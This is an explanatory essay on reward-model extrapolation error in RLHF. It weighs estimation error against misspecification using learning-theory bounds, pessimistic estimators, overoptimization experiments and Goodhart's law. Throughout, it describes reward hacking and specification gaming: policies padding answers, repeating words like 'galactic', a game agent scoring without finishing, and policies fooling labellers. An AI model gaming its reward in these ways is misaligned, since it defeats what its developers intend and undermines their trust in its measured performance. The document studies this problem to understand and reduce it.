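# Reward model errors far outside the preference data: estimation error or misspecification?

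## Reward models, preference data and two textbook kinds of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward qualities that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good prose. Developers first collect people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response to any prompt. They then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to produce responses that score higher.

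A reward model can predict people's choices well on the kinds of response they compared and still give a high score to a bad response of another kind. Training rewards the policy only for its score, so the policy tends to drift toward those responses. Here, extrapolation error means the reward model's error on responses unlike any that people compared. Writers agree that such errors occur but disagree about what kind of error they are, and so about what would reduce them.

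### From comparisons to scores

A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries and responses from 21 language models. When prompted for the name of the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't show whether the reason was accuracy, caution or length.

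Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare responses rather than score them, which is that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. The annotators' judgments then cover only the pairs they are shown. If every rejected response is obviously bad, Zhao points out, a model trained on the data may learn coarse habits of format and refusal but no fine distinctions about truthfulness.

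The usual tool for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂, for a prompt x, depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that outputs a single number.

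Because only differences enter the formula, the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 100 points to every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 4 therefore has no absolute meaning and can't be compared with a 4 on another prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models, and a median across models is meaningless if each has its own constant. They therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. The free constant doesn't cause extrapolation error, though, because it moves all responses to a prompt together and can't change their order.

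### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model alone. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. Its standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

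π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The constant for each prompt cancels here because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, but errors in the score do not. With β = 1, five extra points multiply a response's odds against other responses by about 148, whether the response is better or the points are an error.

Nobody can list every possible response, so training only approaches this solution in small steps. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, then makes the responses above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. After a few hundred steps, the policy may produce kinds of responses that the reference policy almost never did. In the standard set-up, the reward model stays fixed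 throughout, and annotators see none of the new responses.

Developers now mostly train on the result of an automatic check where a program can verify a mathematical answer or run tests on code, so they rely less on learned reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe such verifiable rewards as the standard in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, but argue that preference models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where quality is hard to verify or specify fully. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon placed RLHF last among the eight stages of an open training recipe. They judged its preference reward the most exposed to gaming, and a late stage gives the policy less time to game it. The stage still raised their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from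 38.6% to 53.0%.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when optimization keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward, meaning the quality the designers care about, stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as a regime in which increasing the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts a plateau.

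Researchers can't measure the true reward directly, so they use a stand-in, usually a stronger reward model or an outside benchmark. Baldo and colleagues used benchmarks. They trained one policy against a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences and another against a reward model built on people's preferences between stories, for 200 steps each. The learned reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the benchmark scores fell from their peaks, from 3.69 to 3.37 for the counselling policy on mental-health conversations and from 58.9 to 54.8 for the story policy on creative writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

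Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. In overfitting, performance rises on the training examples and falls on held-out examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at earning the score, but higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal. This seems right as a description of the policy, but it doesn't explain why the scores were wrong. The reward model might have overfitted its comparisons, or it might have been unable to fit them. Lambert lists approximation error, estimation error and optimization error as possible causes, and says it is still an open research question which of them produces the failures.

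### Approximation error and estimation error

Two of those candidates come from a standard piece of learning theory. A training procedure does not choose among all conceivable reward functions. It chooses from a model class, for instance all the functions that a given neural network computes under some setting of its weights. Write R(f) for the average loss of a predictor f on the population from which the training examples came. The excess loss of the fitted model, as Zhao sets it out, then splits in two:

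R(fitted) − R(ideal) = [R(fitted) − R(best in class)] + [R(best in class) − R(ideal)]

The last bracket is the approximation error. It measures what the model class cannot express, and more data does not remove it. Theorists often assume it is zero by assuming realizability, which means that the true reward lies in the model class. If we set aside any failure of the training algorithm to find the best weights, the other bracket is the estimation error. It arises because developers have a finite number of comparisons, and under the usual conditions it shrinks as they collect more.

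Every R in that formula is an average over the distribution that produced the labelled data. Suppose one labelled response in 10,000 runs past 1,000 words, and the reward model scores such responses 10 points too high. The mistake adds 0.001 points to its average error, which an ordinary test would not detect. If optimisation then leads the policy to write only responses of that length, the average error on the policy's responses is 10 points, even though the reward model hasn't changed. If the labelled data contain no response of that length, the mistake adds nothing to either bracket. Zhao therefore gives the change of distribution its own term, writing the risk on new data as the risk on the old data plus a remainder that the classical theory does not control.

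Coverage is how well the labelled responses represent those that a given policy produces. The same dataset can cover the reference policy well and the optimised policy hardly at all. Theorems express coverage as a coverage (or concentrability) coefficient, where larger values mean worse coverage.

### Two meanings of misspecification

A reward model is misspecified when realizability fails, meaning that the true reward is not in the model class. For example, if people have cyclic preferences, preferring response A to B, B to C and C to A, no model that gives each response a single score can reproduce their choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this error.

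Objective misspecification is a different fault, in which what developers optimise, or what the labels record, differs from what the developers want. For example, hurried annotators may favour confident answers over correct ones. Lambert stresses a more general gap, which is that RLHF uses labellers' judgments in a controlled setting as a proxy for what users want later. A reward model could predict those judgments perfectly for every possible response and still be the wrong target. Either fault can occur without the other. For instance, the model class may be too small to contain the true reward even when the labels record exactly what the developers want.

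Much of the literature uses "misspecification" without distinguishing it from estimation error, and sometimes means neither. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking, a common name for a policy's exploitation of errors in its reward, as decision-making under model misspecification. In the same passage they warn that optimisation amplifies estimation error into a large loss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) says that developers estimate the reward from finite preference data, which sounds like the textbook definition of estimation error, but calls the resulting imperfection misspecification. Under this loose usage, any difference between the learned reward and the true one counts as misspecification, so the question of which kind of error it is can't arise.

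### The puzzle

In an example adapted from Zhao, annotators compare answers of between 50 and 200 words. They tend to prefer the longer ones because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns this pattern and gives one point for every 100 words. The true reward also rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, but then falls at the same rate because the extra words are padding. If optimisation leads the policy to write answers of 2,000 words, the reward model gives each answer 20 points, while its true reward is −14.

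Suppose also that the model class contains the true curve, with its bend at 300 words, so there is no misspecification in the strict sense, and that the annotators' choices accurately reflect what the designers want. The developers now collect another ten million comparisons of answers between 50 and 200 words. Their estimate of the curve in that range becomes nearly perfect, and both textbook error terms go to zero. But the score at 2,000 words may not change at all. The error there looks like misspecification because even unlimited data from the same range may not reduce it.

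Suppose instead that the developers show annotators a few thousand pairs that include answers of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and the annotators reject the padded ones. With the same network and loss function, the fitted curve now bends downward and most of the error disappears. An error that shrinks with more labels, without any change to the model class or training objective, looks like estimation error.

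Whether people call the error estimation error or misspecification affects which remedies they favor. Those who attribute it to a shortage of data will want more comparisons or pessimism, which means choosing a policy using an estimate of its reward that is lowered where data are scarce. Those who think the objective is wrong will expect neither remedy to fix the underlying problem.

One view is that the extrapolation error is estimation error, caused by having a limited number of labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) broadly follows this view in bounding the errors that optimisation may exploit when the number of labels is fixed. Another view is that the error is misspecification, because the policy is maximising the wrong function. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) accordingly treats the reward model as a map that distorts true rewards, and examines where on the reward scale the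 distortion does the most damage. Others hold that the data never determined the value of a 2,000-word answer at all. Reward models that perform alike on held-out comparisons then disagree about what an optimised policy writes, which Eisenstein and colleagues call underspecification.

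## The case for calling it estimation error

The view that extrapolation error is estimation error comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose a policy from a fixed dataset. RLHF fits that description when developers train a reward model once and then optimise against it. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning usually assume realizability, which leaves a shortage of data as the only source of harm. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) attributes overoptimization to finite data combined with distribution shift. When the data contain few comparisons of some kind of response, its score is uncertain and may be too high or too low. Optimisation then leads the policy to the responses whose scores are too high. The paper that introduced chi-squared preference optimization, a training method that changes the usual penalty for departing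 from the reference policy, also calls the problem statistical.

The argument is clearest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For this case, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) calculates how much error results from sparse data.

### The error that comparisons control

Zhu and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action. They describe each prompt x and response y by a vector φ(x, y) of d features, and the reward is r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) for some vector of weights θ. In a language model, φ is typically the pretrained network without its last layer. They assume that the true reward has this form, with weights θ*, and that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the annotators' choices most probable, as in ordinary reward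 model training. They simplify by keeping φ fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network.

A comparison between two responses carries information only about their feature difference, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, which Zhu and colleagues call the data covariance. For the error e = θ̂ − θ*, it defines a norm:

‖e‖²_Σ = eᵀΣe = the average of (e · z)² over the compared pairs

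This is the mean squared error in the predicted score gaps, on exactly the pairs that annotators saw. Leaving out a small regularising term, the main lemma is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a constant. The factor γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens, because a choice that annotators make almost every time reveals little about the size of the gap. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

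The lemma does not limit the error along directions in which the compared responses rarely differ, because a large error there barely changes the average. The mistake about rare long responses in the earlier example was an error of this kind.

### From the labelled pairs to the policy

For any direction w in the space of features, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|(θ̂ − θ*) · w| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

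The lemma bounds the first factor on the right. The second is the coverage coefficient for a linear reward, which is larger the less often annotators compared responses that differ along w. For a policy, w is the average feature vector of its responses minus a reference vector v. Any v works, because subtracting the same vector from every response's feature vector changes no ranking.

Ordinary reward training makes no use of the coverage coefficient. The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues does. It considers every weight vector within the lemma's bound of θ̂, values each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the highest such value. For linear rewards the least favourable case has a simple form:

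pessimistic value = estimated value − (the lemma's bound) · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

Their theorem is that the chosen policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order √(d/n) times the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The proof is short. Write J for a policy's true value, P for its pessimistic value, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the chosen one. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − P(π*)] + [P(π*) − P(π̂)] + [P(π̂) − J(π̂)]

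The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The last bracket can't be positive either if the true weights lie within the lemma's bound, because then no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. That leaves only the first bracket, the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. This amount doesn't depend on how well the data cover other policies, so the data can include very few bad responses without doing harm. A policy that maximises the estimated reward lacks this protection, because the model may overrate any poorly covered response.

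Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Among problems with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, every method falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. In the hard problems they construct, only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons (one in 200 when Λ is 20) involve the action whose value decides which choice is best. Since Λ√(d/n) equals √(d/(n/Λ²)), poor coverage has the same effect on the bound as dividing the number of comparisons by Λ². At Λ = 20, 400,000 comparisons give the same bound as 1,000 would at Λ = 1. Probably the best reason to call this estimation error is that the developers have plenty of labels but few that bear on the policy's responses.

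### An example with four responses

Zhu and colleagues prove that plain maximum likelihood can fail with a problem that has one prompt and four possible responses. Their features are

a₁ = (1, 1, 0), a₂ = (1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 0), a₄ = (0, 1, 0)

and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The first feature costs a point and the second adds a tenth of a point. None of the four responses has the third feature, whose weight is there only because the weights must sum to zero. The true rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a₄ is the best response.

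Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. They never see a₄.

The difference a₁ − a₂ is (0, 1, 0), so the n − 1 comparisons all measure the second weight. Annotators prefer a₁ about 52.5% of the time, and with 10,000 comparisons the estimate of that weight will usually be within 0.04 of its true value, 0.1. The difference a₄ − a₃ is also (0, 1, 0), so the fitted model ranks a₄ above a₃, correctly and by about the right margin, although no annotator has seen a₄.

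The model can be badly wrong about a₁, even though annotators have seen it n − 1 times. Whether a₁ is better than a₃ or a₄ depends on the first weight, and the only evidence about that weight is the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. There is a 27% chance that the annotator prefers a₂. If so, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as it can, because a single observed win is most probable if a₂ was certain to win. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 2, which stops the first weight at about 1.36. The model then gives a₁ a score of 1.46, and a policy that maximises the score chooses a₁ and loses one point compared with a₄.

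The table shows this unlucky case for 10,000 comparisons, with the second weight set to exactly 0.1 and a₃ as the reference vector. The lemma's bound is set to 0.03, an illustrative value that is large enough here to include the true weights.

| Response | Comparisons it appears in | True reward | Learned score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 9,999 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
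| a₂ | 10,000 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| a₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The penalties differ because the coverage coefficient is √(n/(n − 1)), or almost exactly 1, for a₄ and about √n, or 100, for a₁. The lemma's bound shrinks like 1/√n as n grows, so the penalty on a₄ goes to zero while the penalty on a₁ stays near 3. Pessimism does slightly worse when data are scarce. With 100 comparisons and the same constants, the penalty on a₄ would be 0.3, and the pessimistic policy would choose a₃ and lose a tenth of a point.

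In the other 73% of cases the annotator prefers a₃, the first weight comes out strongly negative, and even the plain policy chooses a₄. Its expected loss is thus about 0.27 for large n, though the proof establishes only that it is at least 0.1 for n above 500. In a simulation of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, and 100 repetitions at each size, the error on the labelled pairs and the pessimistic policy's loss both shrank as n grew, but the plain policy's loss did not. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show how often such problems arise with language models.

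In the example, none of the extra samples go to the weak direction. Annotators compare a₂ with a₃ once whether n is 1,000 or a million, so the share of such comparisons falls as the dataset grows. If the share stayed at 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of a₂ with a₃. The chance that a₂ wins at least half of those would be below one in 100,000, and plain maximum likelihood would almost always learn that the first feature is bad. The example therefore doesn't show that a fixed source of comparisons can mislead maximum likelihood forever. A defender can reply that real preference data have a long tail, so at any dataset size some features will have appeared in only one or two comparisons. That seems plausible for open-ended text, but it needs its own evidence.

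### Unseen responses and uncovered responses

The estimation-error view needs a more careful statement than the one writers often give, that reward models fail on responses absent from their training data. In the example, the data cover a₄ even though nobody has seen it. Annotators have seen a₁ thousands of times, but always next to a₂, so their choices show that a₁ is slightly better than a₂ and almost nothing about whether either is good.

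*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, makes the distinction more generally. One measure of coverage is the density ratio, which is the largest value, over all responses, of the probability that the policy produces a response divided by the probability that the data contain it. For a policy that writes a₄, the ratio is infinite. It is hardly more useful for ordinary text, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time). If the policy is only 1.1 times as likely as the data source to write each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about 5 × 10²⁰.

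Jiang and Xie point out that when the reward functions are linear, the data need only cover the feature directions that the policy uses, so the coefficient can be finite even where the density ratio is infinite. Estimating a policy's average reward requires even less coverage, because only the policy's average feature vector matters. Suppose that half of a policy's responses have features (1, 1) and half have (−1, 1), and that the data provide no information about the first weight. The average feature vector is (0, 1), so the first weight doesn't affect the average reward. The estimate of the average is then accurate even though the scores of the individual responses may all be wrong, which is a serious limitation if developers also want to choose between responses using those scores.

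Without a result like this, the estimation-error view would be of little use for RLHF. An optimised policy almost never writes a response that an annotator has read word for word, so if every unseen response counted as uncovered, bounds of this kind would never apply to the policy.

But whether a response is covered depends on both the data and the model class. The model extrapolates correctly to a₄ because its class is additive, meaning it assumes that the second feature adds the same amount with or without the first, which is true here. If the class instead gave each of the four responses its own free score, the comparisons would link a₁ to a₂ and a₂ to a₃ but would not link a₄ to any of them, so every score for a₄ would fit the data equally well.

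### A guarantee for general reward functions

Liu and colleagues designed their 2024 theorem for reward classes of any form, including neural networks, which are not linear in their weights. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class and that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R. Their coverage coefficient compares π, the policy to be matched, with a baseline policy, such as the source of the preferred responses in the dataset. For each candidate reward function in the class, they divide its average error about how much better π is than the baseline by its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio, or zero if none is positive. For a linear class, it equals the √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) of Zhu and colleagues. The partial-coverage assumption is that C is finite for π, but not necessarily for other policies.

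Their algorithm makes the policy play against a reward function. For any policy, the opponent picks the reward function that minimises the sum of two quantities, its misfit to the comparisons and the advantage over the baseline that it gives the policy. A spuriously high score doesn't survive this, because the opponent can lower it at no cost in fit wherever the data are silent. The algorithm returns the policy that does best against its opponent. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true reward falls short of π's by at most

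[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(log(M/δ)) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N)

where N is the number of comparisons and M counts how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class closely. For a linear class log M is roughly proportional to d, which brings back the √d of the earlier bound. If log M grows slowly with N, as it does there, the whole expression tends to zero.

The constants are large. When R is 5, the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 22,000. Raising C from 2 to 20 multiplies C² + 1 by 80, and offsetting that would take about 6,400 times as many comparisons. The KL term also excludes any policy that produces responses to which the reference policy assigns zero probability. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding what the error depends on and how it shrinks, but not for calculating how many labels a developer needs.

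Liu and colleagues also turned the algorithm into a practical method. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and adds a term that rewards imitation of the preferred responses. In a three-response example, the true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is that an annotator preferred a to b. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy never writes b, so a policy that writes a half the time and c the other half has the same loss as one that always writes a. With the imitation term added, the policy that always writes a has the lower loss.

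In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, the probability of the preferred responses fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher with the added term. GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the new method over DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, using 150 held-out prompts for each. With so few prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so these margins are weak evidence on their own. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The remedy seems to help somewhat, but this doesn't show what caused the original error, because imitating good responses could help whatever the cause.

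### When the coverage coefficient is infinite

The theorems give no useful bound when the coefficient is infinite, which may be the case that matters most. In the earlier example, annotators compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and the true reward rises until 300 words and then falls. A linear class contains this curve if it has one feature for length and further features that let the slope change at 200, 300, 400 words and so on. But the further features are zero in every comparison, because no answer was above 200 words, so their entries in Σ are also zero. More comparisons from the same range don't change those entries. The coefficient is therefore infinite for a policy that writes 2,000-word answers, and also for the best policy, which writes 300-word answers.

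The reply is that, as Zhu and colleagues remark, the pessimistic guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. The data cover a policy that always writes 200 words, which has a true reward of 2, so with enough comparisons the pessimistic policy will earn almost 2 or more. The plain policy follows the learned slope out to 2,000 words and gets −14. Developers who use the pessimistic policy give up the extra point available at 300 words but avoid the −14.

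This is a good defence of pessimism but a weaker defence of the name "estimation error", because the reward model's score for a 2,000-word answer is as wrong as before. A defender of the name can reply that comparisons of longer answers would make the coefficient finite, and the usual rates would then apply. On that reading, the error is statistical relative to a dataset that the developers could have collected but didn't.

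### When the bound does not shrink

A different objection starts from the nonlinear extension by Zhu and colleagues themselves. They let the reward depend on its parameters in any smooth way and prove a bound like their lemma's. But under the square root, next to the sampling term (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n), there is now a further term:

(α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) · B²

Here B limits the size of the parameters, α₁ limits how fast the reward changes as they change, and α₂ limits the curvature of that dependence. For a linear reward, α₂ is zero and the additional term disappears. For a neural network, α₂ is positive and the additional term doesn't contain n. With rewards between −1 and 1, B = 2, a modest α₂ of 0.1, 1,000 parameters and a million comparisons, the sampling term is about 0.09 and the additional term is at least 3.8. Zhu and colleagues say it remains open how to obtain a bound that vanishes. One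 would hope to prove that a purely statistical harm goes away with unlimited data, but this proof doesn't do so for the reward models that developers actually use.

However, the error may keep shrinking after the bound stops. The same appendix contains a proof that the true parameters minimise the expected loss on the comparisons even when the reward is nonlinear. The leftover term therefore seems to come from the method of proof, which measures error in the parameters and so must account for the curvature. The 2024 theorem avoids this term by measuring error in the predicted score gaps, and its bound tends to zero for nonlinear classes.

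That answers the objection as stated, but the difficulty returns in the coverage coefficient C, which is the largest ratio over every reward function in the class. If the class contains a function that agrees with the true reward on all the pairs annotators might compare, but underrates the policy one hopes to match, the denominator is zero and C is infinite. A larger class is more likely to contain such a function. Jiang and Xie observe that in ordinary supervised learning, someone whose model underfits can move to a richer class and hope to come closer to the target. Here, using a very large network can make realizability believable, but a class that flexible may fit the comparisons in many ways that differ elsewhere. With a small class, C is more likely to be finite, but the true reward may lie outside the class, and then the theorems no longer apply as stated, though theorists have separate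 results for wrong model classes. Calling this estimation error in the textbook sense therefore requires believing that the class is rich enough to contain the true reward and restrictive enough for the comparisons to determine the value of what the policy writes.

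## The case for calling it misspecification

The wrong score for 2,000-word answers in the length example resembles misspecification in that more comparisons from the same range may not reduce the error. People who call extrapolation error misspecification don't have to prove that the true reward lies outside the model class, and nobody can check this for a network with billions of weights. They can argue from what further labelling would achieve, what the policy optimises, and what usually happens when people select hard on a proxy.

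### The unlimited-sample test

Suppose the number of comparisons grows without limit while their source (the prompts, the model that writes the responses and the annotators) stays fixed, and a new policy is optimised against the refitted reward model. The error behaves like misspecification if the new policy still loses true reward because of wrong scores, and like estimation error if that loss shrinks to zero.

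By this test, the error in the four-response problem that Zhu and colleagues constructed is estimation error, provided the one informative comparison remains a fixed share of the dataset. The error in the length example is misspecification, because the source never yields a comparison that would correct the score.

Real data sources are less clear-cut because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. An endless supply of its responses will eventually include padded 2,000-word answers, and annotators will reject them. Taken literally, the test would then class most extrapolation errors as estimation error. But some kinds of response can take very long to appear. Suppose the reference policy wrote the labelled responses, and a share p of them are of one kind. A policy that writes only that kind, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, has a KL divergence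 of log(1/p) from it. At a divergence of 10, p is about one in 22,000, so 100,000 comparisons would contain about nine such responses. At a divergence of 40, p is about one in 2 × 10¹⁷, and no practical dataset would be expected to contain any.

The test therefore makes practical sense only if "unlimited" means the largest number of labels that anyone could pay for. The answer then depends on how far optimisation has moved the policy, so the same reward model can have an estimation problem at a divergence of 10 and a misspecification problem at 40. This makes it harder to treat the two names as different kinds of error, but developers can still use the test to decide when to stop buying more of the same data.

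### The score as the policy's specification

Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's score and the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If a response's score is ten points too high, training raises the response's odds by the same factor whether the error came from too few labels, careless annotators or too small a network. If padding earns those extra points, a policy that pads every answer to 2,000 words has correctly solved the problem the developers set. On this argument, the learned score is the policy's specification, so any mistake in it is a misspecification, whatever the cause.

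Older failures make this case more persuasive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention an agent that earned a high score in a racing videogame without completing the course. Nobody had estimated that reward from labels, so there was no estimation error, yet the agent failed much as a policy does when it exploits a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, class overoptimization of reward models as a special case of specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* likewise places overoptimization within a concern about misspecified objectives that goes back to Norbert Wiener in 1960.

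This argument is too broad, because it would also count ordinary estimation error as misspecification. Gao and colleagues remark that even overfitting can count as optimising a proxy, namely the score on a finite sample. If so, the term "misspecification" no longer distinguishes one kind of error from the other. The damage still depends on the scores of the responses the policy writes, so developers can't infer how serious an error is from its cause.

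This naming problem came up in an online exchange between two AI safety researchers, Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Ryan Greenblatt. Gleave had argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine learning systems remain easy to exploit, and that training a policy on a reward model's score rewards the policy for exploiting the reward model. Greenblatt objected in the comments that in online RLHF, where annotators keep labelling the newest policy's responses, this weakness amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that developers need more labels to get the same result.

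Gleave then listed ways RLHF could fail, including one he called reward hacking, where the reward model fails to predict the labellers' judgement. Greenblatt would call that "poor reward model sample efficiency", and typically kept "reward hacking" for cases where the labellers themselves reward the wrong thing, for instance because the policy has fooled them. Gleave replied with the argument from the policy's specification. He wouldn't call those cases reward hacking, because the reward in reinforcement learning comes from the reward model, and people only supply data for training it.

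Neither Greenblatt nor Gleave cared much about the definitions, and their more substantial disagreement was about fresh labels. Greenblatt held that a reward model need only be right about what the current policy writes, and that fresh labels can keep it right. Gleave accepted that enough rounds of labelling would probably produce an accurate reward model. But he worried that the number of labels might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one, and that a policy might find exploits faster than people could label them. Greenblatt thought that without fresh labels the case was probably hopeless unless there was very strong regularisation, meaning penalties that restrain the optimisation. So the two would probably agree about the result of the unlimited-sample test, which keeps the source fixed, but they disagreed about how practical it would be to change the source.

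### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe several mechanisms behind it, two of which require only selection on a proxy.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a normally distributed true reward and independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

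Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The policy gets less than the scores promise, but the true reward never falls as the proxy rises, so this mechanism alone can't produce overoptimization in which the true reward declines.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This may happen because of a regime change, in which people correctly learned the relationship for the region they observed but a different one applies beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The answer-length example has the same form, with the boundary at 300 words.

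Extremal Goodhart may also happen because of what they call model insufficiency, where the learned relationship is only approximately right and the approximation breaks down outside the observed region. They attribute this to either too few observations to reveal the true relationship or a preference for a simpler measure. In learning theory, the first would be estimation error and the second approximation error. Extremal Goodhart therefore describes extrapolation error under optimisation well, but it doesn't distinguish between these two errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls Goodhart's law a "misspecification-amplifying effect", but the same passage relates the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, which depends on where the data lie.

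Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy to an experiment in which they knew the true reward by construction. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, took the place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the gold score along the way. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

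best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. In both formulas the score starts at zero, rises, and then falls without limit. With best-of-n sampling it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

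They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Their example is also answer length. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers even where people would prefer a short one. They reached this attribution partly by elimination, because regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise can't make the gold score fall. The inference is reasonable, but the fitted curve doesn't show that the damaging responses were unlike those in the training data.

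Length also appears in their discussion of causal Goodhart, where a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length. That error could look identical in the policy's output, but the unlimited-sample test may give a different result. If the source includes some long, uninformative answers, more comparisons from it will train the reward model not to reward length itself. The source has no such comparisons if longer answers are better throughout the labelled range.

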